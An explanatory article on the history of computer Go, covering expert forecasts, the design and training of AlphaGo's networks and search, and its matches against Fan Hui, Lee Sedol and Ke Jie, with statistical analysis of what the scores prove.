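Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers* that, shortly after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the New York Times suggested it might take a hundred years or longer for computers to beat the best humans at Go. Once programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, they could base forecasts on a trend in playing strength. According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, Zen gained four KGS ranks in the three years to 2012.

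In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extrapolated the field's progress and predicted that programs would overtake the best human players in four years, according to Brundage. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 30 people voted on how long it would take a program to hold 6 dan, and 19 said less than a year. One participant in the thread thought that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. The following March, a player in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) recalled that many people had expected programs to stall after reaching the dan ranks, which had not happened.

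Yamashita's forecast was only a year early if the match against Lee Sedol counts as the crossover, but the trend he had extended did not continue. Zen was still only about 5 dan in October 2015, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have pushed his date back if he had repeated the calculation early that year. The forecast came close because DeepMind used a method that was not part of the trend.

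Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used much the same data in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs had been gaining about one dan a year. At that rate, he said, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. His figures imply an earlier date. The best professionals are two or three stones stronger than a new professional, which puts them at about 9 or 10 dan on the amateur scale. A program that was 6 dan in 2012 and gained a dan a year would reach that level in 2015 or 2016. A decade makes sense only if the gap was much wider or progress slowed near the top. Slower progress was a reasonable assumption, since a rank is worth more Elo points among stronger players, but Bostrom did not state it with his estimate.

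Coulom made the most quoted forecast. In 2014 Alan Levinovitz, writing for Wired, asked him when a program would win without a handicap. He said it might take ten years, but added that he did not like making predictions. His caution fits what he told codecentric that year, that the best programs were not improving. He made the forecast months before the first deep networks for Go appeared.

Others were more optimistic. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. According to Alex Champandard, game-AI specialists at a gathering at about that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress. That forecast depended on such an effort, whereas Yamashita and Bostrom had extrapolated from what small teams were achieving.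 Maddison and colleagues also expected considerably stronger programs as GPUs improved, but gave no date.

### "At least a decade away"

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in January 2016 that a program's victory over a professional was "previously thought to be at least a decade away", and Scientific American repeated the claim in *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Coulom had said that it might take ten years and Bostrom that it might take about a decade, but DeepMind turned these estimates into a minimum. An earlier Big Think piece that drew on Levinovitz's article had similarly said that "experts" put computer dominance at least ten years off.

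DeepMind's phrase also describes an easier feat than most of the forecasts did. Bostrom was writing about beating the world champion, and Yamashita and Bowling about superhuman play, while Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional (2p). Someone who expected a program to beat the world champion in ten years should have expected a win over a 2p some years earlier.

Brundage objects that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on computer Go, so claims about what experts thought rest on a few selected remarks. He says that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before the result came out, and he doubts that a formal extrapolation would have given ten years or more. The objection is sound, but his own evidence is just as selective. He wrote in March 2016, after the win over Fan Hui was public, and he is the source for Bowling's remark and Yamashita's forecast. The surviving opinions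 range from four years to about ten, and they are too few and too casual to establish a consensus.

AlphaGo still surprised specialists, even those who knew about the new networks. Ito and Muramatsu (2016), in *Computer Go Using Deep Learning*, an article for Japanese computer scientists, described the move-prediction papers of 2014 and 2015 as a sign of what was coming but said that AlphaGo exceeded what researchers had expected. They were startled by a second kind of network, which judged who was winning. Kato reacted in much the same way when Huang announced the result on the programmers' mailing list, and praised the "interesting idea to train the value network".

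## How did the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui work?

AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, still chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind added a policy network, which suggested moves to the search, and a value network, which estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players, then improved a copy of it through self-play, and finally trained the value network on games that the improved copy played against itself.

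### Imitating strong players

The policy network was first trained on the same task as the networks of 2014, predicting a strong player's move. DeepMind used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan. The team set a million positions aside for testing and trained on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections. The network had 13 layers, and the match version had 192 filters in every layer but the last. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

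The network received the board as 48 grids. Three showed the player's own stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Most of the others held facts that ordinary code had computed, such as how long ago each stone had appeared, how many liberties each group had, and how many stones a move on a given point would capture. Two grids marked the points where a move would win or escape a ladder. Tian and Zhu's networks had lost games by misreading ladders, and DeepMind avoided this problem by giving its network the ladder results directly.

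The paper's headline accuracy of 57.0% belongs to a larger network than the one in the match. That network had 256 filters per layer, and it processed each position in all eight orientations and averaged the results. Silver and colleagues tested several such variants against the match version's network, first with both networks choosing moves directly and then with each of them inside the full AlphaGo program:

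| Filters | Orientations averaged | Input grids | Accuracy | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 (match version) | 1 | 48 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 1 | 12 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 1 | 48 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 | 2 | 48 | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 256 | 8 | 48 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

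The most accurate network was almost useless inside AlphaGo because it took more than eleven times as long to process each position, so the search covered far less. In the second row, the network received only the stones and recent moves, without the precomputed facts. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but it won just 30% of its games against the full version.

Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo*, where they compared the 57% accuracy in move prediction with a previous record of 44%. Clark and Storkey set that record, but Maddison and colleagues, several of whom worked on AlphaGo, had passed it in 2014. Since darkforest predicted moves about as well as AlphaGo, better move prediction does not explain why AlphaGo was so much stronger.

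DeepMind also trained a much simpler move predictor, the rollout policy, to play the simulated games. It relied only on a few hand-written rules and small patterns, 3 by 3 points around a candidate move and a 12-point diamond around the previous move. After training on 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server, it correctly predicted only 24.2% of moves. But it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network. A simulated game of 200 moves therefore takes less than a thousandth of a second with the rollout policy and more than half a second with the network.

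The rollouts contained less Go knowledge than those of the best earlier programs, but they could reuse moves from the search. Whenever the search passed through a move, AlphaGo stored the most probable reply together with the pattern of stones around it. If the same pattern appeared later in a rollout, AlphaGo played the stored reply with high probability. Coulom had said in 2014 that rollouts needed to adapt to the current position in ways like this.

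### Improving through self-play

A network that imitates people learns to play the usual move, whether or not that move wins. In the second stage DeepMind therefore copied the policy network and trained the copy to win. It played games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training adjusted its weights according to the rule

change in weights ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where ρ stands for the weights, p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to its move a in position s, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Without z, this is the rule from the first stage, where a was the human player's move and training always made it more probable. With z, every move from a won game becomes slightly more probable and every move from a lost game slightly less so.

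This is a crude way of assigning credit, since a won game usually contains bad moves too. It works on average because bad moves turn up more often in lost games than good ones do. The copy played 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day on 50 GPUs. Every 500 batches, the team added the current version to a pool, from which it drew opponents at random. If the network had played only against its latest version, it might have learned tricks that worked only against that opponent.

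The team later repeated this stage, replacing z with z minus the value network's estimate for the position, which helped a little. If the estimate is 0.9, meaning an almost certain win, then a win counts for only 0.1 and a loss for −1.9, so the learning concentrates on surprising results.

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from, a gain of about 240 Elo points. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations a move. Tian and Zhu's best network had won 72.6% against Pachi at the same setting. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the network could defeat "state-of-the-art Go programs" without any search, but Pachi was four KGS ranks below Crazy Stone and Zen.

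### Estimating who is winning

The value network takes a position and estimates the average result if the self-play network played both sides to the end, as a single number between −1 (the player to move loses) and +1 (the player to move wins). Nobody knows the result under perfect play, and the self-play network was DeepMind's strongest available substitute. The value network resembles the policy network, with one extra input grid for the colour to play and a few more layers at the end that reduce the board to one number.

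The team first tried to train the network on every position in the KGS games, paired with the game's result, but this failed. They measured the error as the mean squared difference between the estimate and the result, so an estimate of 0.6 in a game that the player won adds 0.16. The error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The 160,000 games contain about 184 positions each, and successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. The network could therefore learn to recognise each game and recall who had won it instead of learning what makes a position good, which would not help it with new games.

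DeepMind's solution was to take only one position from each game, and that required some 30 million games. No archive had so many, so the team generated them by self-play in three phases:

1. The program picked a random number between 1 and 450 and played that many moves, less one, with the network that imitated people, whose games varied more.
2. It then played one legal move completely at random.
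3. The self-play network took both sides for the rest of the game.

Each game added only one position to the training set, the one just after the random move, together with the game's final result. The first two phases produced a wide variety of positions, some lopsided. Because the self-play network made all the later moves, the result was a fair sample of what the value network had to estimate. Training took a week on 50 GPUs. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had memorised very little.

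Silver and colleagues then compared the value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games. The value network was more accurate than the average of 100 fast rollouts at every stage of the game. It came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts in which the self-play network chose all the moves, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo's search stores three numbers for each move in its tree. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move. N is the number of simulations that have followed the move, and Q is their average result on the scale from −1 to +1. At each position a simulation follows the move with the highest

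score = Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

where ΣN is the total number of simulations that have continued from the position and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term is a bonus, as in UCT, but now it is proportional to the prior.

Suppose that 900 simulations have continued from a position, so √ΣN is 30, and that the network gave nearly all its probability to three moves:

| Move | Prior (P) | Simulations (N) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Score |
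|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 700 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.35 | 190 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.03 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

A has the best prior, the best average and 70 times as many simulations as C, but the search tries C next because ten simulations are too few to rule it out. A fourth move with a prior of 0.01% would have a bonus of only 0.015 even if no simulation had tried it, so the search would ignore it, whereas UCT would have tried it at least once.

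When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives its estimate v, and a fast rollout to the end of the game gives a result z of +1 or −1. The program combines them as

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

with λ set to 0.5, so the two count equally. If v is 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, V is 0.6. Adding this to C's record raises its average from −0.05 to 0.01 and its score to 0.38, so the next simulation also goes to C. If the rollout had ended in a loss, V would have been −0.4, C's score would have dropped to 0.29 and the search would have returned to A.

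Programmers call this selection rule PUCT. The Chess Programming Wiki's page on the American computer scientist Christopher D. Rosin traces it to his Go program, Greenpeep. In *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, Rosin (2009) analysed a gambler who receives a rough tip about a set of slot machines beforehand. The guaranteed limit on the gambler's losses, compared with always playing the best machine, normally grows with the square root of the number of machines. The tip replaces that factor with 1/M, where M is the share of confidence it places on the best machine. For 250 moves the square root is about 16, so, constants aside, the tip improves the guarantee if it gives the best move more than about 6%. Rosin's formula subtracts a penalty from moves with low priors, whereas AlphaGo's multiplies the bonus by the prior. His proof also assumes that each machine's odds stay fixed, while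 a move's average result shifts as the search tree grows. The proof explains why a prior helps when there are many moves, but its guarantee does not extend to AlphaGo.

The networks were far slower than the rest of the search, so AlphaGo ran them on GPUs while CPUs handled the tree and the rollouts. A new position joined the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it. A fast pattern-based predictor supplied temporary move probabilities until the policy network's were ready. Many simulations ran at once, so the program counted three imaginary losses against a move while a simulation was exploring it, to keep them from all following the same line.

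AlphaGo played the move it had simulated most often, as earlier programs did. It kept the relevant part of the search tree for its next turn and continued searching while its opponent was thinking. It resigned if its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%. It had no opening book, and it didn't use RAVE, a method of sharing statistics between positions that most earlier programs used, because RAVE added nothing once the policy network supplied the priors.

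The priors came from the network that imitated people, although the self-play network had beaten it in over 80% of games. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better this way. They suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training pushes the network towards a single best move. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so if self-play training lowers a good move's prior from 20% to 1%, the move gets about a twentieth of the simulations until its results improve. If the network's top-rated move is a mistake, the search is then slow to find the alternative. This explanation is plausible, but the team only presumed it and published no test of it. The value network, by contrast, worked better when its training games came from the self-play network. It only had to estimate who would win, and games between stronger players are a better guide to that.

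Few of these parts were new. The rule for learning from wins and losses dates from 1992, and a program that learned to evaluate positions by playing itself had become superhuman at backgammon in the 1990s. In Go, the same approach had produced only weak kyu-level play on small boards. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writes that AlphaGo consisted of "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to students in her reinforcement learning class at Cornell. The step that had surprised Kato and other specialists was making a value network work on the full board.

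### Tests against other programs

DeepMind ran AlphaGo on a single machine in a tournament against the Go programs Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go, with five seconds per move. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. The one loss was probably to Zen, because AlphaGo's rounded win rate was 99% against Zen and 100% against each of the others.

AlphaGo ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs in the tournament, while Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs, Pachi and Fuego had 16 each, Zen had 8 and GNU Go had one. The team gave each rival the best configuration it supported, and none of them used GPUs. Because the tournament compared complete systems, its results cannot show how much of AlphaGo's lead came from its design.

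The handicap games measure AlphaGo's lead better than the lopsided score does. AlphaGo gave its opponents four stones, or three free moves, and won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Professionals had lost to Crazy Stone at nearly the same handicap at the UEC Cup, but those were only two games, played at slower time limits, so the comparison is weak.

The handicap games also show that a single rating scale fits the results only loosely. DeepMind rated AlphaGo 364 points above Crazy Stone and 477 above Zen when those programs received four handicap stones. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo should have won 89% and 94% of those games, but it won 77% and 86%, so its lead over its strongest rivals was smaller in direct play than its rating implied.

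For the match against Fan Hui, DeepMind used a version that spread the search over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in total. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version and every game against the other Go programs it played.

### The match against Fan Hui

Fan Hui, who lived in France and had won the last three European championships, came to DeepMind's London office for a private match from 5 to 9 October 2015. Each morning he played a formal game with an hour per player, followed by three 30-second periods, and each afternoon an informal game with only those periods. Fan chose these time limits, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

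| Date | Formal game | Informal game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | AlphaGo won by 2.5 points | Fan Hui won by resignation |
| 6 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | AlphaGo won by resignation |
| 7 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | AlphaGo won by resignation |
| 8 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | AlphaGo won by resignation |
| 9 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | Fan Hui won by resignation |

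Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match. DeepMind asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him what the event was, and sponsored a London tournament instead of paying him. Manning wrote in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) that the games used an ordinary board and clock. Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan's moves into the computer. According to the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence*, Manning thought the games met full tournament conditions and that Fan was at no disadvantage against a machine.

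Manning told Scientific American that he had expected Fan to win. He had played AlphaGo himself before the match and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly of dan strength but doubted that it was at professional level, since it seemed to make a couple of elementary errors. Fan told AFP, in *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), that at the start he "never imagined" he could lose.

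Manning's commentary in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* draws on conversations with Fan and Huang and on notes by the Korean professional Hajin Lee. The first game was quiet and close. The margin was almost certainly 2.5 points, as DeepMind reports, rather than the 1.5 Manning gives. Under Chinese rules the two sides share 361 points, so unless a seki leaves some of them neutral, Black's lead before komi is an odd number, and subtracting it from the 7.5-point komi cannot give 1.5.

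By Manning's account, AlphaGo was far from flawless, and Fan lost partly through his own blunders. In the second game, AlphaGo made a mistake at move 45 that Fan failed to punish. The third game was Fan's best chance. AlphaGo gave away a large corner for too little in return, then made a plainly bad move at move 60. Fan was winning until he overreached at move 65 and then made further errors. He was so upset afterwards that he went for a walk. He also made costly mistakes in the last two games, both of which opened with moves from the afternoon games.

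AlphaGo rarely attacked unless it was behind. This fits its training, which rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty, so it gained nothing by taking risks to increase its lead. Fan told Scientific American that people get tired or want too much to win, whereas AlphaGo was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall".

AlphaGo won eight of the ten games. If the players were equal, a given player would win at least eight about 5% of the time, so AlphaGo was probably stronger, but ten games are too few to show by how much. Both of Fan's wins came in the fast games. He believed that longer time limits would have helped him, because AlphaGo moved quickly and left him little time to think during its turns. His better results in the fast games are only weak evidence against this, because if his two wins had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in the five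 fast ones 22% of the time.

DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, the day before its paper appeared in *Nature*, when professionals could begin studying the formal games. Lee was impressed by AlphaGo's strength and thought it better than Fan, but doubted that it could compete with the world's best players. By then DeepMind had arranged a match with Lee Sedol for March. Professional players who had analysed the games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game against him, according to the University of Toronto. At those odds, its chance of winning at least three games out of five was below 1%. But the estimate was for the October version, which DeepMind had since improved.

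## What did the matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie show?

Professionals who had studied the games against Fan Hui expected Lee Sedol to win, and so did Lee. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) recalls thinking, when Google invited him, that the match would be a casual experiment and an easy victory. When DeepMind's Huang announced the win over Fan to other programmers in January 2016, he wrote that the next match was to see "whether we finally have a Go program that is stronger than any human". Five games were too few to settle this. It was settled by the 63 games that a later version played against individual professionals between December 2016 and May 2017.

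### The match in Seoul

Lee played AlphaGo Lee, the version DeepMind had prepared for him, at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. He was 33, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, and had won the Korean Myungin title a few weeks before. He was one of the best players alive, though Ke Jie of China had been first in Coulom's world rankings since late 2014.

The players used Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Each had two hours, twice as much as in Fan's formal games, followed by three periods of 60 seconds. Huang again placed the program's stones, while the program ran on Google's servers in the United States. Lee received $150,000 for playing and another $20,000 for the game he won. DeepMind gave the winner's prize of $1 million to charities and Go organisations.

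| Game | Date | Black | Moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee | 186 | AlphaGo |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | 211 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee | 176 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | 180 | Lee |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee | 280 | AlphaGo |

Every game against Lee ended with a resignation. Lee opened the first with an odd seventh move, apparently to test the program in an unfamiliar position, and AlphaGo responded well. Cho Hanseung, a Korean professional, thought AlphaGo had improved greatly since October. In the third game Lee attacked hard and later started a complicated ko. Older Monte Carlo programs had wasted their ko threats, but AlphaGo evaluated its lead as safe enough to play elsewhere during the fight. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, and David Ormerod analysed the match for a Go website. After three games they concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any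 known human player, but Lee won the fourth.

### Move 37 of game two

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line, but Lee's was on the fourth, where pressing it down gives White more territory along the side. In *From games to biology and beyond*, his tenth-anniversary account of the match, Hassabis (2026) writes that the commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Dean recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a person would have played the move at 1 in 10,000.

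The engineers' figure probably came from the policy network, which had learned to predict human moves. If so, the search had to overcome a very low prior. AlphaGo Fan's selection formula gives an untried move with that prior a bonus of only 0.015 after 900 simulations. After a million, the bonus is 0.5, which is enough for the search to try even a move rated quite unlikely. David Silver later gave AlphaGo Lee's speed as 100,000 moves a second, as Okun reported for the American Go Association. If one such "move" means roughly one simulation, a million takes about ten seconds. After that first try, move 37 could attract more simulations only through good results, so the program must have chosen it because the value network and rollouts evaluated the resulting positions highly, not because it was imitating people.

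Hassabis calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because both players chose those moves with the stone already on the board. An called the move rare and intriguing, but he also called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he had never felt ahead. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was high from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was leading.

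The move changed Lee's opinion of the program. He had thought of it as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In April 2026 he met Hassabis in Seoul for the first time since the match. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *10년 만에 다시 만난 하사비스-이세돌* (2026), Lee said there that he had been proud of his creative play until AlphaGo made him feel like a frog in a well, a Korean idiom for someone with a narrow view of the world.

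### Move 78 of game four

Lee had already lost the match when the fourth game began. Playing White, he took territory in the corners and along the edges, let AlphaGo build up the top and the centre, and invaded there. He seems to have wanted one large fight to decide the game, since AlphaGo was so good at collecting small gains. By move 76 commentators had begun to think he was losing. His move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional, called it a divine move and said he had not seen it coming.

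AlphaGo answered badly. At move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. Lee was ahead by move 92. The program resigned when its estimate fell below 20%, whereas AlphaGo Fan had played on until its estimate fell below 10%.

Ormerod suggested that the search had missed the danger. Because it concentrated on probable moves, it may have overlooked an improbable line that began with move 78. He was guessing, since DeepMind had not yet published an analysis. Alternatively, the search may have examined the right positions and the networks misjudged them. More computing time would help with an overlooked line but would do much less for a wrong evaluation. DeepMind seems to have blamed the training. In May 2017, Hassabis said his team had worked to close a "knowledge gap", either by teaching AlphaGo to handle such positions or by having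 it teach itself. He added that they could not be sure the gap was closed until the program had played someone like Ke Jie, according to an article on techyes.

Between moves 87 and 101 AlphaGo played a string of very bad moves. Ormerod recognised these as typical of Monte Carlo programs, and Dickhut had noticed something similar in Crazy Stone in 2014. A program that picks the move with the best chance of winning has little basis for choosing between sensible moves once they all seem to lose. It may then choose a crude threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it, even though the threat worsens the program's position when the opponent answers.

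The rules called for a random draw of colours in the fifth game, but Lee asked for Black because he thought that AlphaGo was stronger with White and that beating it with Black would mean more. AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early in the lower right corner, and Lee took the lead. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional who commentated in English, suspected that the program had missed the "tombstone squeeze". People learn this trick as a pattern, but a program that has to calculate it must read a long sequence of moves. AlphaGo had drawn level by move 90 and won after 280 moves in the longest game of the match.

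At the 2026 reunion, Hassabis picked out moves 37 and 78 as symbols of machine creativity and human intuition, according to The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026). If Ormerod was right, AlphaGo's search spent enough simulations on the improbable move 37 in game two to find that it was good, but too few on move 78, also improbable, in game four.

### Sixty fast games

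On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister began beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to another server, FoxGo, after 30 games. Many people soon suspected it was a program because it played ten games a day with hardly any rest. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. On 4 January 2017, with the score at 59–0, Huang revealed in the server's chat that he was operating Master. Master then beat Gu in the last game. The European Go Federation reported that Hassabis confirmed it was a new prototype of AlphaGo and said that official, full-length games would follow.

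Master's opponents included Ke Jie, who lost three times, and Park Junghwan of South Korea, who lost five times. Professionals ranked 9 dan played 33 of the 60 games, but a few of the early opponents were ranked as low as professional 1 dan. Master won 45 games by resignation, one on time and 14 on points, two of them by half a point. It also won the two games in which its operator entered a different move from the one the program had chosen.

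Fortune (2017) described AlphaGo's moves as unconventional, with consequences that appeared only many turns later. Ke said that after thousands of years no human had touched "the edge of the truth of Go".

All sixty games were fast. In most of the first 30, players had only three periods of 20 seconds. Later they usually had one minute followed by three periods of 30 seconds. The slowest game was against Nie Weiping, a 9-dan professional in his sixties, who got 60-second periods because of his age. The results therefore show how strong professionals are when they have less than a minute for each move.

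### Ke Jie in Wuzhen

DeepMind tested the program under long time controls in May 2017 at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China. Ke Jie, who was 19 and had won four international titles, played three games against it. Each side had three hours, followed by five 60-second periods.

| Date | Black | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Ke | 289 | AlphaGo won by half a point |
| 25 May | AlphaGo | 155 | AlphaGo won by resignation |
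| 27 May | AlphaGo | 209 | AlphaGo won by resignation |

Ke prepared for the first game by studying Master. He opened with moves at the 3-3 points, where the third lines from two edges cross. In January, Master had revived this old way of taking a corner. "I copied some moves that AlphaGo liked to use in past games," he said in Google's *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017). One of AlphaGo's replies, a cut, shocked him because he thought no human would play it against another human, but when he analysed it later, he found it was very good.

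Ke finished seven points ahead on the board but lost by half a point after the komi of 7.5. Hassabis called this "the closest margin possible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. The margin does not mean that Ke nearly won, because AlphaGo, as it had against Fan, played to maximize its chance of winning rather than its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. It gives up points whenever doing so makes the result safer, so its margins shrink towards the end of games that it has already won and show almost nothing about the difference in strength.

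Five leading professionals also played together against AlphaGo at the summit and lost. On the last day, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the summit had been the program's final match event. They also released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself at full-length time limits. Shi Yue, a 9-dan professional and former world champion, said the games were how he imagined "games from far in the future".

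### What changed between versions, and the three-stone claim

DeepMind gave few details of the later versions until October 2017, when Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They describe two main changes between October 2015 and March 2016, besides faster hardware. The team trained larger networks for longer and changed the games from which the value network learned. The policy network had played these games without search for AlphaGo Fan, but for AlphaGo Lee the complete program played them, searching quickly at each move, and the team repeated the process several times. The value network therefore learned who wins when both sides play much better moves.

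Master extended this to the policy network, which learned to predict the moves that the complete program chose after searching, rather than only the moves people played. Since searching improves on the network's initial choice of move, training the network on the search results made the next search stronger, and the team could repeat this many times. Master ran on a single machine with about a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computing power.

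Accounts differ on how much Master relied on human knowledge. According to Okun's report, Silver said at a forum in Wuzhen on 24 May that Master had trained entirely on self-play games. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that training began with human games and that Master kept the hand-made input features and the rollouts. The paper is more precise and probably right. Silver may have meant only the later stages of training.

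In the same talk, Silver compared the versions in handicap stones. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master could give three to AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind measured these handicaps in games between programs. According to forum user pookpooi's notes on the talk, *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, the newer handicap games had no komi, unlike the four-stone games of 2015, so three stones were worth two and a half free moves.

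These figures do not fit DeepMind's ratings very well. The AlphaGo Zero paper puts AlphaGo Lee 595 Elo points above AlphaGo Fan and Master 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, yet DeepMind described both gaps as three stones. A free move would then be worth about 240 points in the first case and about 450 in the second. A free move is worth more among stronger players, but Labelle's estimate for professionals was about 300, so 450 looks high. Rounding to whole stones may explain part of the difference, and the ratings come from games played at five seconds a move.

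The claim that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee is even harder to apply to people. If AlphaGo Lee was at least as strong as Lee Sedol, and Master was three stones stronger in human terms, then Master was at least three stones above the best professionals, which is about where the common estimate put perfect play. Yet AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, so Master was well short of perfect. Either perfect play is further away than people thought, or a three-stone gap between programs means less than one between people.

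Silver warned that the handicaps might not carry over to human players. Professionals at the event reasoned that a version of AlphaGo given three extra stones starts far ahead, so it plays safe moves and lets its opponent catch up, just as AlphaGo had let Ke come within half a point. A person might keep more of that advantage. One forum member asked why DeepMind did not give Ke two stones in his next game, which would have tested the claim directly. Pookpooi suggested in reply that the obstacle was on the professionals' side. DeepMind played no handicap games against people at the summit.

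### What the scores can prove

A match score can be used to estimate a lower limit on the winner's rating lead. For any chance p of winning a single game, we can calculate how often a player would do at least as well as the actual score. If that is less than 5% of the time, we reject p as too low. The lowest remaining p is a lower limit with 95% confidence, and the Elo formula converts it into a rating difference. For 60 wins out of 60, p^60 = 0.05 gives p = 0.951, which is odds of about 19.5 to 1, or a lower limit of 516 points on the lead.

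| Result | Most likely lead | Lowest lead at 95% confidence | Chance of doing as well if the sides are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–1 against Lee | 241 | −113 | 19% |
| 3–0 against Ke in Wuzhen | no finite value | −94 | 12.5% |
| 6–0 against Ke, with the online games | no finite value | 75 | 1.6% |
| 33–0 against 9-dan players online | no finite value | 409 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 60–0 online | no finite value | 516 | 1 in 10^18 |

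AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee fits best with a lead of about 240 Elo points, but a program somewhat weaker than Lee could have won by that score with a little luck. The score is much better evidence that professionals had underestimated AlphaGo. They had given it a 5 to 10% chance in each game, and even at 10% it would win four or more games out of five less than once in 2,000 matches. By March 2016 AlphaGo was clearly a match for the very best players, but it was still uncertain whether it was better than them. Ke had not played it, and according to the techyes article, he might well have beaten the 2016 version.

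Lee doesn't seem to regard the 2016 version of AlphaGo as out of reach for newer programs either. In March 2026 he returned to the hotel where he had played it to try a Go program that an AI system had built in about 20 minutes around an open-source engine. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reports that after a short game he said the program seemed to have surpassed the AlphaGo of 2016. His brief impression on stage is weak evidence, though few people have a better basis for the comparison.

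The 3–0 win over Ke is weak evidence by itself and does not rule out that Ke was slightly stronger. Master's 60–0 record is much stronger evidence, with some qualifications. The opponents varied in strength, so the lower limit of 516 points applies to Master's average chance of winning, which includes some easy games. Counting only the games against 9-dan players still gives a lead of more than 400 points. Some people also played several times, and their games are not fully independent evidence, since a style that suits the program once will probably suit it again.

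Speed is the most serious of the three. People make more mistakes when they have 30 seconds a move, and they might recover some of the gap with three hours. But for Ke to equal AlphaGo, the extra time would have had to add several hundred more Elo points to his strength than to the program's. The slow games give no sign of that. Ke lost all three in Wuzhen, and Fan Hui had done better in his fast games than in his slow ones.

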